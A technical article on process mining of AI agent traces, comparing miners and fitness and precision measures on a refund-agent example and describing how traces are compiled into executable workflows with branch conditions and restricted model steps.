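The first is a prefix tree, which has a separate state for each distinct beginning of a run. The refund log produces nine states: the empty start, L, LP, LPF, LPFR, LPFD, LF, LFP and LFPR. The tree reproduces the log exactly, but it has no path for a run that departs from the recorded sequences.

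The second step merges all states with the same last activity. LP and LFP both become "P", LPF and LF become "F", and LPFR and LFPR become "R". Six states remain, because there is always one for each activity and one for the start, however long the log is. Merging never removes a transition, so the merged model can still reproduce every run that the tree could.

The third step drops any transition that occurred exactly once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. The refund log has no such transition, so all eight stay: one from the start to L and the seven in the table of counts.

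The automaton is a directly-follows graph with a memory of one step, which explains both its usefulness and its main weakness. In three of the datasets, knowing the previous activity reduced the entropy of the next one by 51% to 68%, so neighbouring pairs captured most of these agents' behaviour. From 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the method produced an automaton with 25 states, including loops between searching and opening files and between editing code and running it. Building such an automaton took about a tenth of a second.

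But the automaton stores only the last step, so it can't track whether both refund checks have happened. In state "F", it allows a refund whether or not the policy check came earlier, so it accepts LFR. It also accepts LPR, which gives a refund without a fraud check, and LPFPFR, which alternates between the checks. It rejects the harmless LFPD because P–D never occurred. Skipped steps are a problem in real data too. When Cho and colleagues deleted single steps from runs of a phone-support agent, the automaton failed to detect 39% of the deletions.

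The automaton also accepts a run that stops in any state. This suits a monitor, which must follow runs still in progress, but a workflow needs a definite end. Cho and colleagues do not propose executing the automaton, which would first require adding the missing memory.

The models from the ten runs treat the same sequences quite differently:

| Model | LPFD (in the log) | LFPD (not in the log) | LFR (no policy check) |
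|---|---|---|---|
| alpha algorithm | leaves a token behind | leaves a token behind | rejects |
| heuristics miner | leaves an unfinished branch | leaves an unfinished branch | rejects |
| inductive miner | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| last-activity automaton | accepts | rejects | accepts |

### One refund in the wrong order

Suppose the log has an eleventh run, LPRF, in which the refund comes before the fraud check. A delayed timestamp may have swapped the two events, or the agent may have issued the refund too early. The algorithms can't distinguish these cases, and the shop doesn't want that order in its workflow either way.

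F and R now each directly follow the other somewhere in the log, so the alpha algorithm treats them as parallel. The model loses the place that made refunds wait for the fraud check, and a refund then needs only the policy check. This would happen even if the log held thousands of other runs.

The heuristics miner is more robust, but only with enough data. With eleven runs, the score for F–R falls from 0.83 to 4/7, or 0.57. P is now the strongest predecessor of R, and D is the strongest successor of F, so the heuristics miner also drops the arrow from the fraud check to the refund. If the log had a hundred times as many correct runs in the same proportions, one such error would leave the score at 499/502, or 0.99, and the arrow would stay.

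The new arrow from R to F creates a path from the refund back to the checks, so the inductive miner's first cut puts P, F and R in one group and D in another. In the finished tree, the lookup comes first. The fraud check then runs in parallel with a policy check and an optional refund, and an optional decline comes last. The tree is sound, but it allows LPFRD, which both refunds and declines the same request, and LPF, which does neither.

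A common variant of the inductive miner filters noise by removing rare arrows from the graph before it looks for cuts. Removing the R–F arrow, which occurred once, restores the original cuts. But the filter uses only frequency, so a threshold that removed every arrow with fewer than three occurrences would also remove F–D, the only arrow that leads to a decline.

The automaton's filter keeps the error. The transition from R to F occurred once, but a refund normally ends the run, so this is the only transition out of R, and the filter makes an exception for such transitions. The automaton then accepts LPRFR, which pays the customer twice.

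Filtering by frequency works when errors are rare and scattered. If the agent regularly pays before the fraud check, all of these methods will eventually treat that sequence as part of the procedure, and someone who knows the shop's rules has to remove it.

### Mining rules instead of paths

Declarative discovery looks for rules that the runs satisfy, and the resulting model allows any sequence that breaks none of them. The algorithm starts from templates such as "a must happen at least once", "b may happen only after a" or "a and b never happen in the same run". It fills in the templates with activities from the log and keeps the rules with enough support, which is the share of runs that satisfy them. DECLARE is a widely used language for such rules.

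The refund log supports rules of very different quality:

| Rule | Runs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| a refund may happen only after a fraud check | 10 of 10 |
| a refund and a decline never happen in the same run | 10 of 10 |
| a fraud check comes immediately before any decline | 10 of 10 |
| every run includes a refund | 8 of 10 |
| the policy check comes before the fraud check | 7 of 10 |

The shop would want the rule about fraud checks before refunds, and the missing P–D pair does not affect it. If the required support is 90%, the rule is also kept when the eleventh run is added, because 10 of 11 runs satisfy it. The rule about declines also has perfect support, but this is an accident, because only two runs contain a decline and the other eight satisfy the rule by not containing one. It would forbid LFPD. The rule that every run includes a refund would stop the agent from declining anything.

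The support threshold and the choice of templates both matter a great deal if software is going to enforce the rules at run time. A list of rules permits everything it does not mention, so unless the algorithm looks for a rule that limits a run to one refund, the list allows two. A process tree for the same log would reject the second refund without a special rule.

Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, mined both paths and rules from eight years of GitHub records. The records came from Commitizen, an open-source software project, and covered 21,488 events and 589 user accounts. A program assigned each account to one of eight roles, such as issue reporter, maintainer or technical writer, based on what that user had done. From each role's records, the researchers then built a directly-follows graph that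 could track several linked objects, such as an issue and the code changes for it. They also used the inductive miner to produce a BPMN diagram, and declarative discovery to find rules with a support of at least 50%.

The rules were informative for only two roles, issue reporters and automated accounts. The records of every other role contained just one type of activity, so there was no order to discover. The amount of data ranged from 16,037 events for issue reporters to 15 for the engineers who maintained the build systems. One printed rule requires that an issue be closed at least once. At a support threshold of 50%, such a rule could pass even if nearly half the issues were still open, so it is more a description of common practice than a safeguard.

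An AI coding tool then used the models, the rules and written summaries of each role to build an application with five agents. It used the rules for policy checks and for points where an agent must seek approval. The tool merged four of the mined roles into a single agent for writing code because their work looked similar, so the mined material only partly determined the design. Language models still make many of the choices when the application runs. In three simple tests, the application sent each issue to a suitable agent, including a documentation request to the technical writer. Bala and colleagues present these tests only as checks that the application works at all.

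They also asked ten students and researchers to read the specifications of four agents and rate them from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for how clearly the specifications described the agents' tasks and required inputs, but only 2 for how clearly they described when an agent may act alone and when it must wait for approval. The technical writer agent scored 1.5 on this second measure, as readers could not tell whether it would publish its changes or only draft them. The participants were not practising engineers and did not see the agents run, so the exact ratings mean little. Still, a low score for autonomy is to be expected from records that show who changed or closed something and when, but not whose permission they needed.

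## Measuring fitness, precision and overgeneralisation

The four models mined from the refund log allow different sequences, so a shop that wants to execute one of them needs a way to compare them. Process miners mainly use fitness (how much of the log a model reproduces) and precision (how little else it allows), both scored from 0 to 1. Each score has several formulas, and the choice can change which model scores best.

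The simplest fitness score is the share of runs that the model reproduces from start to finish. The alpha algorithm's net reproduces eight of the ten refund runs, so it scores 0.8. This score counts a long run with one wrong step as a complete failure, but the more common formulas give partial credit.

### Token replay

Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, send each run through the Petri net and count tokens. The replay fires the transition for each event in turn. If an input place is empty, the replay adds the missing token and carries on. This gives four counts: tokens produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining at the end (r). The token that starts the case counts as produced, and the token that leaves the end place counts as consumed. The score is:

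fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

These are the counts for the alpha net:

| Trace | Runs | Produced per run | Consumed per run | Missing per run | Remaining per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPFR | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LFPR | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LPFD | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Each decline leaves the policy check's token unconsumed. Over the ten runs, the net produces 60 tokens and consumes 58, with 2 remaining and none missing. Fitness is therefore ½(1 − 0/58) + ½(1 − 2/60), or 0.983.

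The net mishandles every decline in the log despite that near-perfect score. The position of the leftover tokens is more useful than the score. Both tokens lie between the policy check and the refund, so an engineer can see that the decline step lacks an input.

Token replay can also understate a fault, as Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge. Suppose the shop's model required the policy check and then the fraud check. A run that skipped both would have one missing token and one remaining token, the same as a run that skipped only one, because the replay treats consecutive skipped steps as a single gap.

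*Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) describes two further problems. If a net has silent transitions or several transitions with the same label, a run may have more than one route through it, and the score depends on which route the replay takes. Adding a faulty run can also raise a log's fitness. In the paper's example, a faulty run of four steps scores 0.833, and adding a second faulty run of five steps raises the score to 0.846 because a larger share of the second run's steps are correct.

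### Alignments

An alignment compares a run with the most similar sequence that the model allows. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, call this the state of the art. The algorithm pairs up the two sequences step by step, using three kinds of move:

- a synchronous move, where the run and the model take the same step
- a log move, where the run contains a step that the model does not allow there
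- a model move, where the model requires a step that the run lacks

Each mismatch has a cost. As *I Will Survive* (2022) explains, analysts often set it to 1 for a log move or a model move and 0 for a synchronous move. The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost, and the fitness of a run is:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment / cost of the worst case)

In the worst case, no steps match, so every event in the run is a log move and every step in the model's shortest sequence is a model move.

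Suppose the refund agent produces a new run, LPR, which pays the customer without a fraud check. Its best alignment with the inductive miner's model has one model move:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | L | P | – | R |
| Model | L | P | F | R |

The alignment cost is 1 and the worst-case cost is 7, from three events in the run plus four steps in the model, so the fitness is 1 − 1/(3 + 4), or 0.86. Token replay on the equivalent Petri net gives 0.80, because one of the five consumed tokens is missing and one of the five produced tokens is left over.

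Alignments avoid the main faults of token replay. They penalise two skipped steps twice as much as one, and the result does not depend on an arbitrary route through the model. But they are slow to compute because the algorithm has to search many possible sequences. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, returned to token replay because alignments scale poorly, especially for long traces. Agent runs can contain hundreds of steps, so they are likely to have this problem. Faster approximate algorithms may miss the best alignment and so understate how well a run fits the model.

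### How a high score can hide a grave fault

A fitness of 0.86 is a mild penalty for a payment without a fraud check. With equal costs, the score depends only on the number of mismatches and the lengths of the sequences. Here are four faulty runs, all aligned with the inductive miner's model:

| Run | What went wrong | Mismatches | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPPFR | the agent checked the policy twice | 1 | 0.89 |
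| LPFRR | the agent paid the customer twice | 1 | 0.89 |
| LPR | the agent never checked for fraud | 1 | 0.86 |
| LPRF | the agent checked for fraud after paying | 2 | 0.75 |

A double payment lowers the fitness score as much as a repeated policy check. Skipping the fraud check lowers the score less than running it too late, because a misplaced step counts as both an extra step and a missing one.

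Averaging over a log hides such faults further. If 20 of 1,000 refund runs skip the fraud check and the rest are correct, the average fitness is 0.997. Rozinat and van der Aalst's invented example of an insurance company shows the same effect with token replay. The company must consult an expert on every high-value claim. Its log contains 1,459 claims, 252 of them high-value. About a fifth of the high-value claims (51) never went to an expert, but the log's fitness is still about 0.995.

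One remedy is to give serious mismatches a higher penalty. If skipping the fraud check has a penalty of 10 and every other mismatch has a penalty of 1, LPR's fitness falls to 1 − 10/(3 + 13), or 0.38. Somebody has to choose these penalties. *History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking* warns that people often set them by judgement and make mistakes, and proposes calculating them from past runs. That method is meant to find the most probable explanation of a mismatch, which is useful for diagnosis. It would not help the shop decide how serious a missing fraud check is, because how often an agent skips a step doesn't show how much harm skipping it causes.

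When a step must never be missing, counting the runs that skip it is better than taking an average. Rehse and colleagues describe rule-based conformance checking, which derives separate rules from the model and reports which ones each run breaks. The shop could then require that no refund skips the fraud check, whatever the overall fitness.

All the scores above also measure only the order of steps. If the agent makes both checks and then refunds $400 for a $40 pair of shoes, the run's fitness is still 1. Rehse and colleagues mention extensions that check data and the people or systems responsible for each step, but these need a model that includes rules for them.

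### Counting what a model allows

Choosing a model by fitness alone would favour the most permissive one. The flower model, which allows any activity at any time, reproduces every possible log perfectly, but it would also let the refund agent pay a customer ten times before looking up the order. A low precision score indicates that a model is too permissive.

An early precision measure divided the number of distinct sequences in the log by the number the model allows. The inductive miner's model allows four sequences and the log contains three of them, so it scores 0.75. This measure isn't useful for models with loops, because they allow infinitely many sequences and so all score 0. The last-activity automaton can alternate between the two checks forever, so it would get the same score as the flower model.

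A more widely used measure, escaping edges, looks at one step at a time. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, explain how it works. For each distinct beginning of a run, the analyst lists the next steps that occurred in the log and the next steps that the model allows. An escaping edge is a step that the model allows but that never occurred at that point. Common beginnings count for more:

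precision = sum of (visits × observed next steps) / sum of (visits × allowed next steps)

One version of the measure counts a visit each time an event occurs after that beginning. This gives the following table for the refund log:

| Steps so far | Visits | Observed next | Allowed by the inductive miner's model | Allowed by the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | L | L | L |
| L | 10 | P, F | P, F | P, F |
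| LP | 7 | F | F | F, R |
| LF | 3 | P | P | P, R, D |
| LPF | 7 | R, D | R, D | P, R, D |
| LFP | 3 | R | R, D | F, R |
| Weighted total | | 57 | 60 | 80 |

The flower model allows all five activities before each of the 40 events, for a total of 200. A model that simply lists the three observed sequences allows nothing extra, so its total is 57. All four models have a fitness of 1, but their precision differs widely:

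| Model | Precision | Accepts LPR |
|---|---|---|
| list of observed sequences | 57/57 = 1.00 | no |
| inductive miner | 57/60 = 0.95 | no |
| last-activity automaton | 57/80 = 0.71 | yes |
| flower model | 57/200 = 0.29 | yes |

The automaton fully accepts the refund without a fraud check, so a conformance check against it would give LPR a perfect score. A new run's fitness is therefore informative only if the model is strict enough to rule out bad runs.

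The list is a poor model despite having the best scores. Syring and colleagues point out that a log rarely contains every legitimate sequence, so a model also needs to generalise, which neither score measures.

### Why better fitness can cost precision

A model that leaves out part of the log can score higher on precision. Suppose a model allows only the most common sequence, LPFR, so that a workflow built from it would refund every customer. The other five runs each have two mismatches and score 0.75, so the average fitness is 0.875. Precision is still 1.00, because the usual method first takes each run that doesn't fit the model and replaces it with the closest sequence the model allows.

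Analysts sometimes combine fitness and precision into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean, as in *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026). The model that always refunds gets 0.93 and the last-activity automaton gets 0.83. These scores don't reveal that the first model can't decline a request or that the second can skip the fraud check.

Changing a model to reproduce more of the log tends to make it allow more sequences that aren't in the log. The inductive miner's original tree can't reproduce the faulty eleventh run, LPRF, so its fitness for the eleven runs is 0.98. Mining a new tree from all eleven raises the fitness to 1, but the new tree allows ten sequences instead of four, including LPFRD. This happens because the miner can't add LPRF alone and has to loosen a whole block of the tree, which allows other orders too.

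Despite this loss, the new tree scores 70/73, or 0.96, on the precision formula above, slightly more than the original tree's 0.95. The formula counts only the choices before an event that occurred, and the new option to decline comes after the last event of a run. Tax and colleagues also describe a version that counts every visit to a state, including the final one. With that version, the original tree still scores 0.95 because it allows nothing after a refund or a decline, while the new tree falls to 70/82, or 0.85.

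This detail matters for an agent that moves money. If the original tree allowed any number of further refunds after the first, it would still score 0.95 with the first version, but 0.84 (57/68) with the second. Neither version counts the new tree's option to stop after LPF with the request undecided, because stopping is not an event.

### Overgeneralisation and the criticisms of precision

Overgeneralisation means allowing sequences that the log does not support and the task does not justify. Precision measures only whether the log supports a sequence. The inductive miner's model has a precision of 0.95 rather than 1 because it allows LFPD, a decline after both checks, which the shop would probably approve. A second model could allow only the observed sequences and LFR, a refund without a policy check. It would have one escaping edge, from LF to R, at a point that three runs pass, so its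 precision would also be 57/60, or 0.95. The two models have identical fitness and precision, although only the second removes a safeguard.

An analyst should therefore read the list of escaping edges as well as the score. The refund log's list is short enough that someone who knows the shop's rules could approve or reject each edge. The list may be far longer for a model with dozens of activities.

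Tax and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They propose five axioms for precision measures, and none of the measures they examined satisfies all five. A measure should always return the same result for the same log and model. A model that allows more unobserved behaviour should not score higher. Every model that forbids some behaviour should score higher than the flower model. Two models that allow the same sequences should score the same. Adding runs that fit the model to the log should not lower the model's precision.

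One small counterexample uses a log with the single run abc and two drawings of the flower model, one with additional silent transitions. Both drawings allow exactly the same sequences, but a common variant of escaping edges gave 0.33 without the additional transitions and 0.52 with them. The silent transitions created extra states with few choices, which raised the average. A stricter model, in which every run has to start with a, scored 0.44, lower than the drawing with the additional transitions. Different miners add different numbers of silent transitions, so a small gap in precision between their nets may reflect how the nets are drawn.

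The same variant uses only one best alignment per run, though a run may have several. In LPR, for example, the missing fraud check could go either before or after the policy check, and each choice leads through different states. Using all best alignments would avoid this arbitrary choice, but for the flower models the computation had not finished after eight hours.

In another of their examples, one model lets a step repeat without limit and another caps it at two executions. The unlimited model scored 0.6 and the capped one 0.5 on projected precision, a measure that compares small groups of activities. An engineer who limited an agent's retries would therefore see precision fall, even though the limit makes the procedure stricter.

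*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2018) introduces measures based on entropy. They measure how quickly the number of possible sequences grows with length, because counting the sequences fails for loops. Precision compares the growth for behaviour shared by the log and the model with the growth for the whole model. If the model allows more behaviour but the shared behaviour stays the same, precision falls. In Syring and colleagues' later comparison of eleven precision measures, the entropy-based one was among the few that never penalised a model for dropping behaviour that the log did not contain.

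This makes the scores more consistent, but it does not settle every comparison. Tax and colleagues' axioms compare two models only when one allows everything the other does. The researchers see no obvious rule for models that each allow something the other forbids. The axioms therefore don't rank the inductive miner's model, which allows LFPD but not LPR, against the last-activity automaton, which allows LPR but not LFPD. The fraud check, rather than the gap between 0.95 and 0.71, gives the shop good reason to prefer the inductive miner's model.

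### The standard miners on real agent traces

Cho and colleagues' tests of the three classical miners show how the trade-off works out for real agents. These are the results for five of their ten datasets, with fitness first and precision second:

| Dataset | Alpha algorithm | Heuristics miner | Inductive miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software fixes) | 0.05 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.13 |
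| WebArena (web tasks) | 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.98 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.46 |
| tau2-bench telecom (phone support) | 0.46 / 0.25 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.42 |

The alpha algorithm's fitness, between 0.05 and 0.63, is too low for it to be usable. The other two miners have a fitness of at least 0.95 on all ten datasets, but their precision is low. Cho and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.45 for the heuristics miner and 0.25 for the inductive miner, although the values in their table average slightly less, 0.42 and 0.24. By comparison, *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* reports a precision of 0.90 for the heuristics miner on a business log.

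An escaping-edges precision of 0.25 means that about three quarters of the next steps the model allows never occurred at that point in any logged run. Software that enforced such a model would block very little. The refund log's precision of 0.95 is therefore not typical of the inductive miner's results on agent traces.

Part of the problem is the number of activity labels. The inductive miner's precision is between 0.23 and 0.46 on the four datasets with six to nine labels, but between 0.10 and 0.17 on the five with 17 to 24. When a miner falls back on allowing activities in any order, each additional label adds another permitted step at almost every point. Coarser labels therefore raise the precision score, even when they don't distinguish a refund from a decline.

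The telecom result probably has the same cause. Cho and colleagues attribute its high score of 0.80 to an especially constrained workflow. But the alpha algorithm creates one transition per activity, and its telecom net has only four transitions. The scores therefore seem to come from a log with four labels, although the dataset has 42 elsewhere in their work. The 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that phone support follows a strict procedure.

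The datasets also mix different requests, such as changing a booking and cancelling one. The results show that a standard miner does not produce a procedure worth executing from a mixed agent log. Sorting the runs by intent before mining should raise precision, but these results can't show by how much.

### Rejection of random and altered runs

Cho and colleagues evaluate their own automaton differently, defining fitness as the share of a run's events that it can follow and precision as the share of invalid sequences that it rejects. They created invalid sequences by drawing activities at random and by shuffling the steps of real runs. The automaton rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. These figures are not comparable with the classical miners' precision of 0.00 to 0.80, which they mention alongside them.

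A single forbidden pair of neighbouring steps is enough for a model to reject a sequence, so a model that allowed half of all possible pairs would still reject about 99.8% of random ten-step sequences. The refund log's five activities can form 625 four-step sequences. The automaton accepts five of these and the inductive miner's model accepts four, which gives rejection rates of 99.2% and 99.4%. Their precision differs far more, at 0.71 for the automaton and 0.95 for the inductive miner's model. Testing on random sequences therefore shows that the automaton is not a flower model, but it barely distinguishes a loose model from a strict one.

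Small changes to real runs are a harder test, and closer to what an agent might do wrong. Cho and colleagues made four kinds of single change to runs from seven datasets:

| Change | Share that the automaton rejected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| swapping two neighbouring steps | 93–100% |
| inserting a step | 90–100% |
| replacing a step | 77–100% |
| deleting a step | 61–98% |

Deletions are the hardest to catch. LPR, for example, is an LPFR run without its fraud check. Removing each step in turn from the ten refund runs gives 40 shortened runs. The automaton accepts 28 of them, including 16 in which the agent pays the customer after only one of the two checks. The inductive miner's model rejects all 40, because it requires both checks and a final decision.

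## From a process model to an executable workflow

The inductive miner's model rejects every shortened refund run, but software still can't execute the model. At the refund step, it allows either a payment or a decline, with no condition for choosing between them, and it doesn't specify which order to refund or how much to pay. To run the procedure, software also needs the arguments of each call, the data flow (which result supplies which argument) and a test at each branch.

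In the raw run shown earlier, the agent paid with the arguments A-107 and $40. Suppose the lookup returns a full order record with the order number, customer number, item, price and delivery date. The workflow then needs these sources:

| Step | Argument | Source |
|---|---|---|
| look up order | order number | customer's message |
| check policy | item | order record |
| check fraud | customer number | order record |
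| refund | order number | order record |
| refund | amount | order record |

The source of the amount matters most. If the customer wrote "please refund my $40", a program that copied the amount from the message could get this run right, but it would also pay $400 to the next customer who asked for $400, whatever the shoes had cost. Taking the order number from the record also ensures that the refund is for the order the agent checked.

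*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even detailed written instructions leave such sources unclear. The instructions came from skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent consults for a recurring task. A model turned each skill and request into programs without seeing a run. Of 84 benchmark tasks, 32 had a program that visibly failed and ten had one that returned a wrong answer without reporting an error. Compiling and running the programs once typically used 1.24 times as much model text as letting the agent follow the skill directly. When the model could also read one completed run, repeats of the same request used 74% to 81% less text than the original agent, with comparable results.

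### Tracing each value to its source

Raw traces rarely record which call supplied an argument, as *AgentTrails* (2026) points out, so a compiler has to infer it. It can look for the same value in an earlier result, but some matches are accidental. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) lists typical false matches, such as values the user had already given, common dates and short numbers. A match on an amount like $40 can easily be accidental. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) therefore matches only distinctive strings, such as web addresses and file names, that occur in exactly one result, and it treats even these matches as reuse of text, not as proof that one call depended on the other. Asking the agent for its sources does not solve the problem either, since *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) ranks an agent's own statements as the weakest kind of evidence.

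TraceCompiler, the system of El Yadouni and Li, is stricter. It requires not only that one call supplied a value the other used, but also that the value could not have come from anywhere else. The compiler has to rule out the user's message, fixed information in the prompt, the tool's default values and every other earlier call. For each dependency it keeps, it stores a record that a reviewer can compare with the trace. For the refund amount, the record might be:

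- **Call and argument:** refund, amount
- **Value:** $40
- **Presumed source:** the price returned by the order lookup
- **Alternatives excluded:** the message names no amount, the payment tool has no default, and no other earlier call returned $40

If the customer had mentioned $40, or the agent had looked up two orders at that price, the compiler would mark the dependency as "suspected". It reports suspected dependencies but does not use them to set the order of steps. Someone who knows the shop's procedure would have to confirm where the $40 came from.

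The compiler also assigns each argument to one of five classes, which determine whether a model has to supply it at run time:

| Class | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| constant | the same in every trace and not taken from the request | the shop's currency |
| user input | taken from the request | the order number for the lookup |
| copied output | passed on unchanged from an earlier call | the price |
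| transformed output | calculated from an earlier result | the price in cents |
| model or dynamic | needs interpretation at run time | a reason code for the return |

A login token counts as a copied output even if it is the same in every trace, because it can expire.

The rule requires the order lookup to come before the two checks and the payment, but it doesn't require the checks to come before the payment, because the payment takes no argument from either of them. Software that followed only data flow could pay the customer while the checks were still running. The payment waits for the checks only because the branch condition reads both results. A compiler that removes accidental ordering can therefore also remove a safeguard, unless it finds that condition or a person supplies it.

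### How accurate the rule is

El Yadouni and Li tested a simple program that applies the rule on T1, the artificial travel dialogues. Each dialogue comes with code that shows which call produced each variable, so the true dependencies are known. Numbered placeholders hid variables in the calls' arguments. To find the source of each placeholder's value, the program excluded any earlier call that also took that placeholder as input, since a call that uses a value can't have produced it. It then chose the most recent remaining call.

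The test covered 15,775 dependencies. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that were real, recall is the share of real dependencies that the program found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pair of consecutive calls | 0.584 | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| consecutive pairs that recur across many traces | 0.617 | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| every earlier call with every later one | 0.231 | 0.998 | 0.376 |
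| matching values, most recent source | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.936 |

About four in ten pairs of consecutive calls had no dependency between them. Requiring a pair to recur, much as the heuristics miner does, barely helped. A workflow that copied the order of neighbouring calls would therefore impose many unnecessary constraints. The comparison favours the last method, though, because only that method had access to the placeholders.

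El Yadouni and Li then kept the exclusion step and varied how the program chose among the remaining calls:

| Choice of source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| most recent | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| random | 0.403 | 0.440 |
| second most recent | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| earliest | 0.146 | 0.073 |

On average, 8.2 calls were left after the exclusion step, so most of the accuracy came from choosing the most recent one. Another version, closer to the rule as stated, reported a dependency only when a single candidate remained. Its precision was 1.000 and its recall was 0.071. The program did not know what kind of value each tool returns, and that knowledge would have excluded more candidates.

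The full compiler, a language model that follows written instructions, can use such knowledge. It correctly identified 248 of 250 dependencies in 48 dialogues. The result comes from a single run of an unrecorded model version, and the individual predictions are unpublished. Nearly every repeated placeholder in T1 marks a real dependency, so the test measured how well the methods choose between possible sources, but not how well they reject an accidental match such as the $40.

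On AppWorld, the program version had 0.993 precision and 0.970 recall for the 563 login links from the replay. El Yadouni and Li call this only a consistency check because they had used a similar rule to fill in the masked tokens.

### A money request and a playlist

El Yadouni and Li compiled two AppWorld tasks, using three runs of each. In the first, the agent requests money through the payment app Venmo. It logs in, finds the recipient, creates the request and reports back. The workflow needs three calls for each of two runs and five for the third, so 34 recorded calls become 11, assuming the user is already logged in. The compiler found that the payment request depends on the login token. It also traced a phone password to a call nine steps earlier, which a method that compares only neighbouring calls would have missed.

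In two runs the agent found the recipient in the Venmo friend list, and in the third it used the phone's contacts. The traces don't show what determined the choice, so the compiler left it to the model. It did not add a rule to try Venmo first, because searching two address books for only a first name could send a request to the wrong person.

To test the workflow, the researchers held out each run in turn and allowed only the ways of finding a recipient that the other two runs had used. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks on the final state of the apps, including all seven on each of two runs. On the third, the recipient was not in the friend list and neither of the other runs had used the contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting money. The researchers had no software to execute the workflow format, so they translated the steps into calls by hand and replaced the model decision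 with rules written for this task. The result therefore depends on this translation and these rules as well as on the compiled workflow.

They had also believed that the workflow needed both address books, but when they tested it, the phone's contacts alone were enough for all three runs. A trace shows what an agent did, but not whether another approach would have worked. Their first correction was also wrong, because the test program had dropped a search argument, which made the friend list look less useful than it was.

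The compiler returned no workflow for the playlist task because the log didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs. TraceCompiler's instructions forbid leaving an irreversible choice like this to a model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have less evidence than the compiler. The task might well have compiled if the log had included the user's request and separate labels for the two actions.

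This restriction still leaves a risky decision to a model. In the money request, the model chooses the recipient at run time, and El Yadouni and Li recommend an approval step before any such action. They don't know how often the compiler would decline a task, because they tried it on only two of the 56 available tasks.

### Finding the branch conditions

The missing condition in the money request probably depends on whether the friend search found a match. Decision mining can learn such conditions from a log that records results. Rozinat and van der Aalst's *Decision Mining in Business Processes* treats each choice between branches as a classification problem. Each run becomes a table row containing the data recorded before the choice and the branch taken. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, which predicts the branch through a series of tests on that data. The tests along each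 path form a guard, a condition that must hold before the workflow takes the branch that path leads to. In their insurance example, a claim gets a full check if the policy is normal and the amount is above 500, and a simpler check otherwise.

The columns must contain only information available before the choice is made. If they included the payment result, "paid" would predict a refund perfectly but would be useless for deciding whether to pay.

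Suppose the refund log had recorded the following data:

| Runs | Days since delivery | Fraud risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 to 24 | low | refund |
| 1 | 41 | low | decline |
| 1 | 12 | high | decline |

A decision tree could decline every high-risk request, then split the rest by days since delivery. Any limit between 24 and 41 days fits the log. An algorithm that takes the midpoint would choose 32.5 days, so the workflow would refund customers on days 31 and 32, although the shop's policy allows only 30. The right guard compares the days since delivery with the period that the policy check returned. An ordinary decision tree tests one column at a time, so it can't discover this comparison unless an engineer adds a column for the days remaining. Rozinat and van der Aalst expect decision mining to stay semi-automatic because a person has to decide which data are relevant and what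 they mean.

Skipped steps can also corrupt the table. If an agent handles two orders in one run and checks only the first for fraud, a carelessly written program would copy the first order's low risk to the second. De Leoni and Mannhardt's *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* describes how to avoid this by marking the value as missing where an alignment reveals a skipped check.

Some choices do not follow from the recorded data. A person may have relied on something that the log leaves out, or an agent may have treated identical cases differently. Earlier methods produced rules that permitted exactly one branch for any combination of data. *Decision Mining Revisited*, by Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, instead allows overlapping rules, so the same data may permit more than one branch. Overlapping rules can describe past behaviour more faithfully, but a workflow still has to take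 one branch. Where the rules mined from the refund log overlap, the shop would need to set a clearer policy or leave the choice to an AI model or a person.

### Limiting what a model may return

García-Carrasco and colleagues build workflows from three types of step, which differ in what they can return:

| Type | Output | What the software can check | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | the result of code or a tool call | the change in the system | compare dates, pay the refund |
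| DECIDE | a label from a fixed set, a score or a probability | whether the answer is one of the declared options | is the item damaged, wrong or unwanted? |
| GENERATE | any value in the required format | the format only | write a reply to the customer |

An EXECUTE step never calls a model. A DECIDE step may affect which step comes next, but the software makes the transition, and an answer outside the declared options stops the run. Text from a GENERATE step can never determine the next step. A reviewer can therefore count the model calls on each route in advance.

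The options for a DECIDE step may come from live data. In the task of following musicians of a given genre, for example, a model matches the request to one of the genres in the music app. The alarm workflow has two DECIDE steps, one for the kind of alarm and one for moving it earlier or later. Both only turn words in the request into labels that code then uses, so neither selects a route. In the song-deletion workflow, code reads both the year and the comparison from phrases such as "before 2021", although another compilation of the same traces left the comparison to a model. None of the three main workflows has a GENERATE step, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that need free text.

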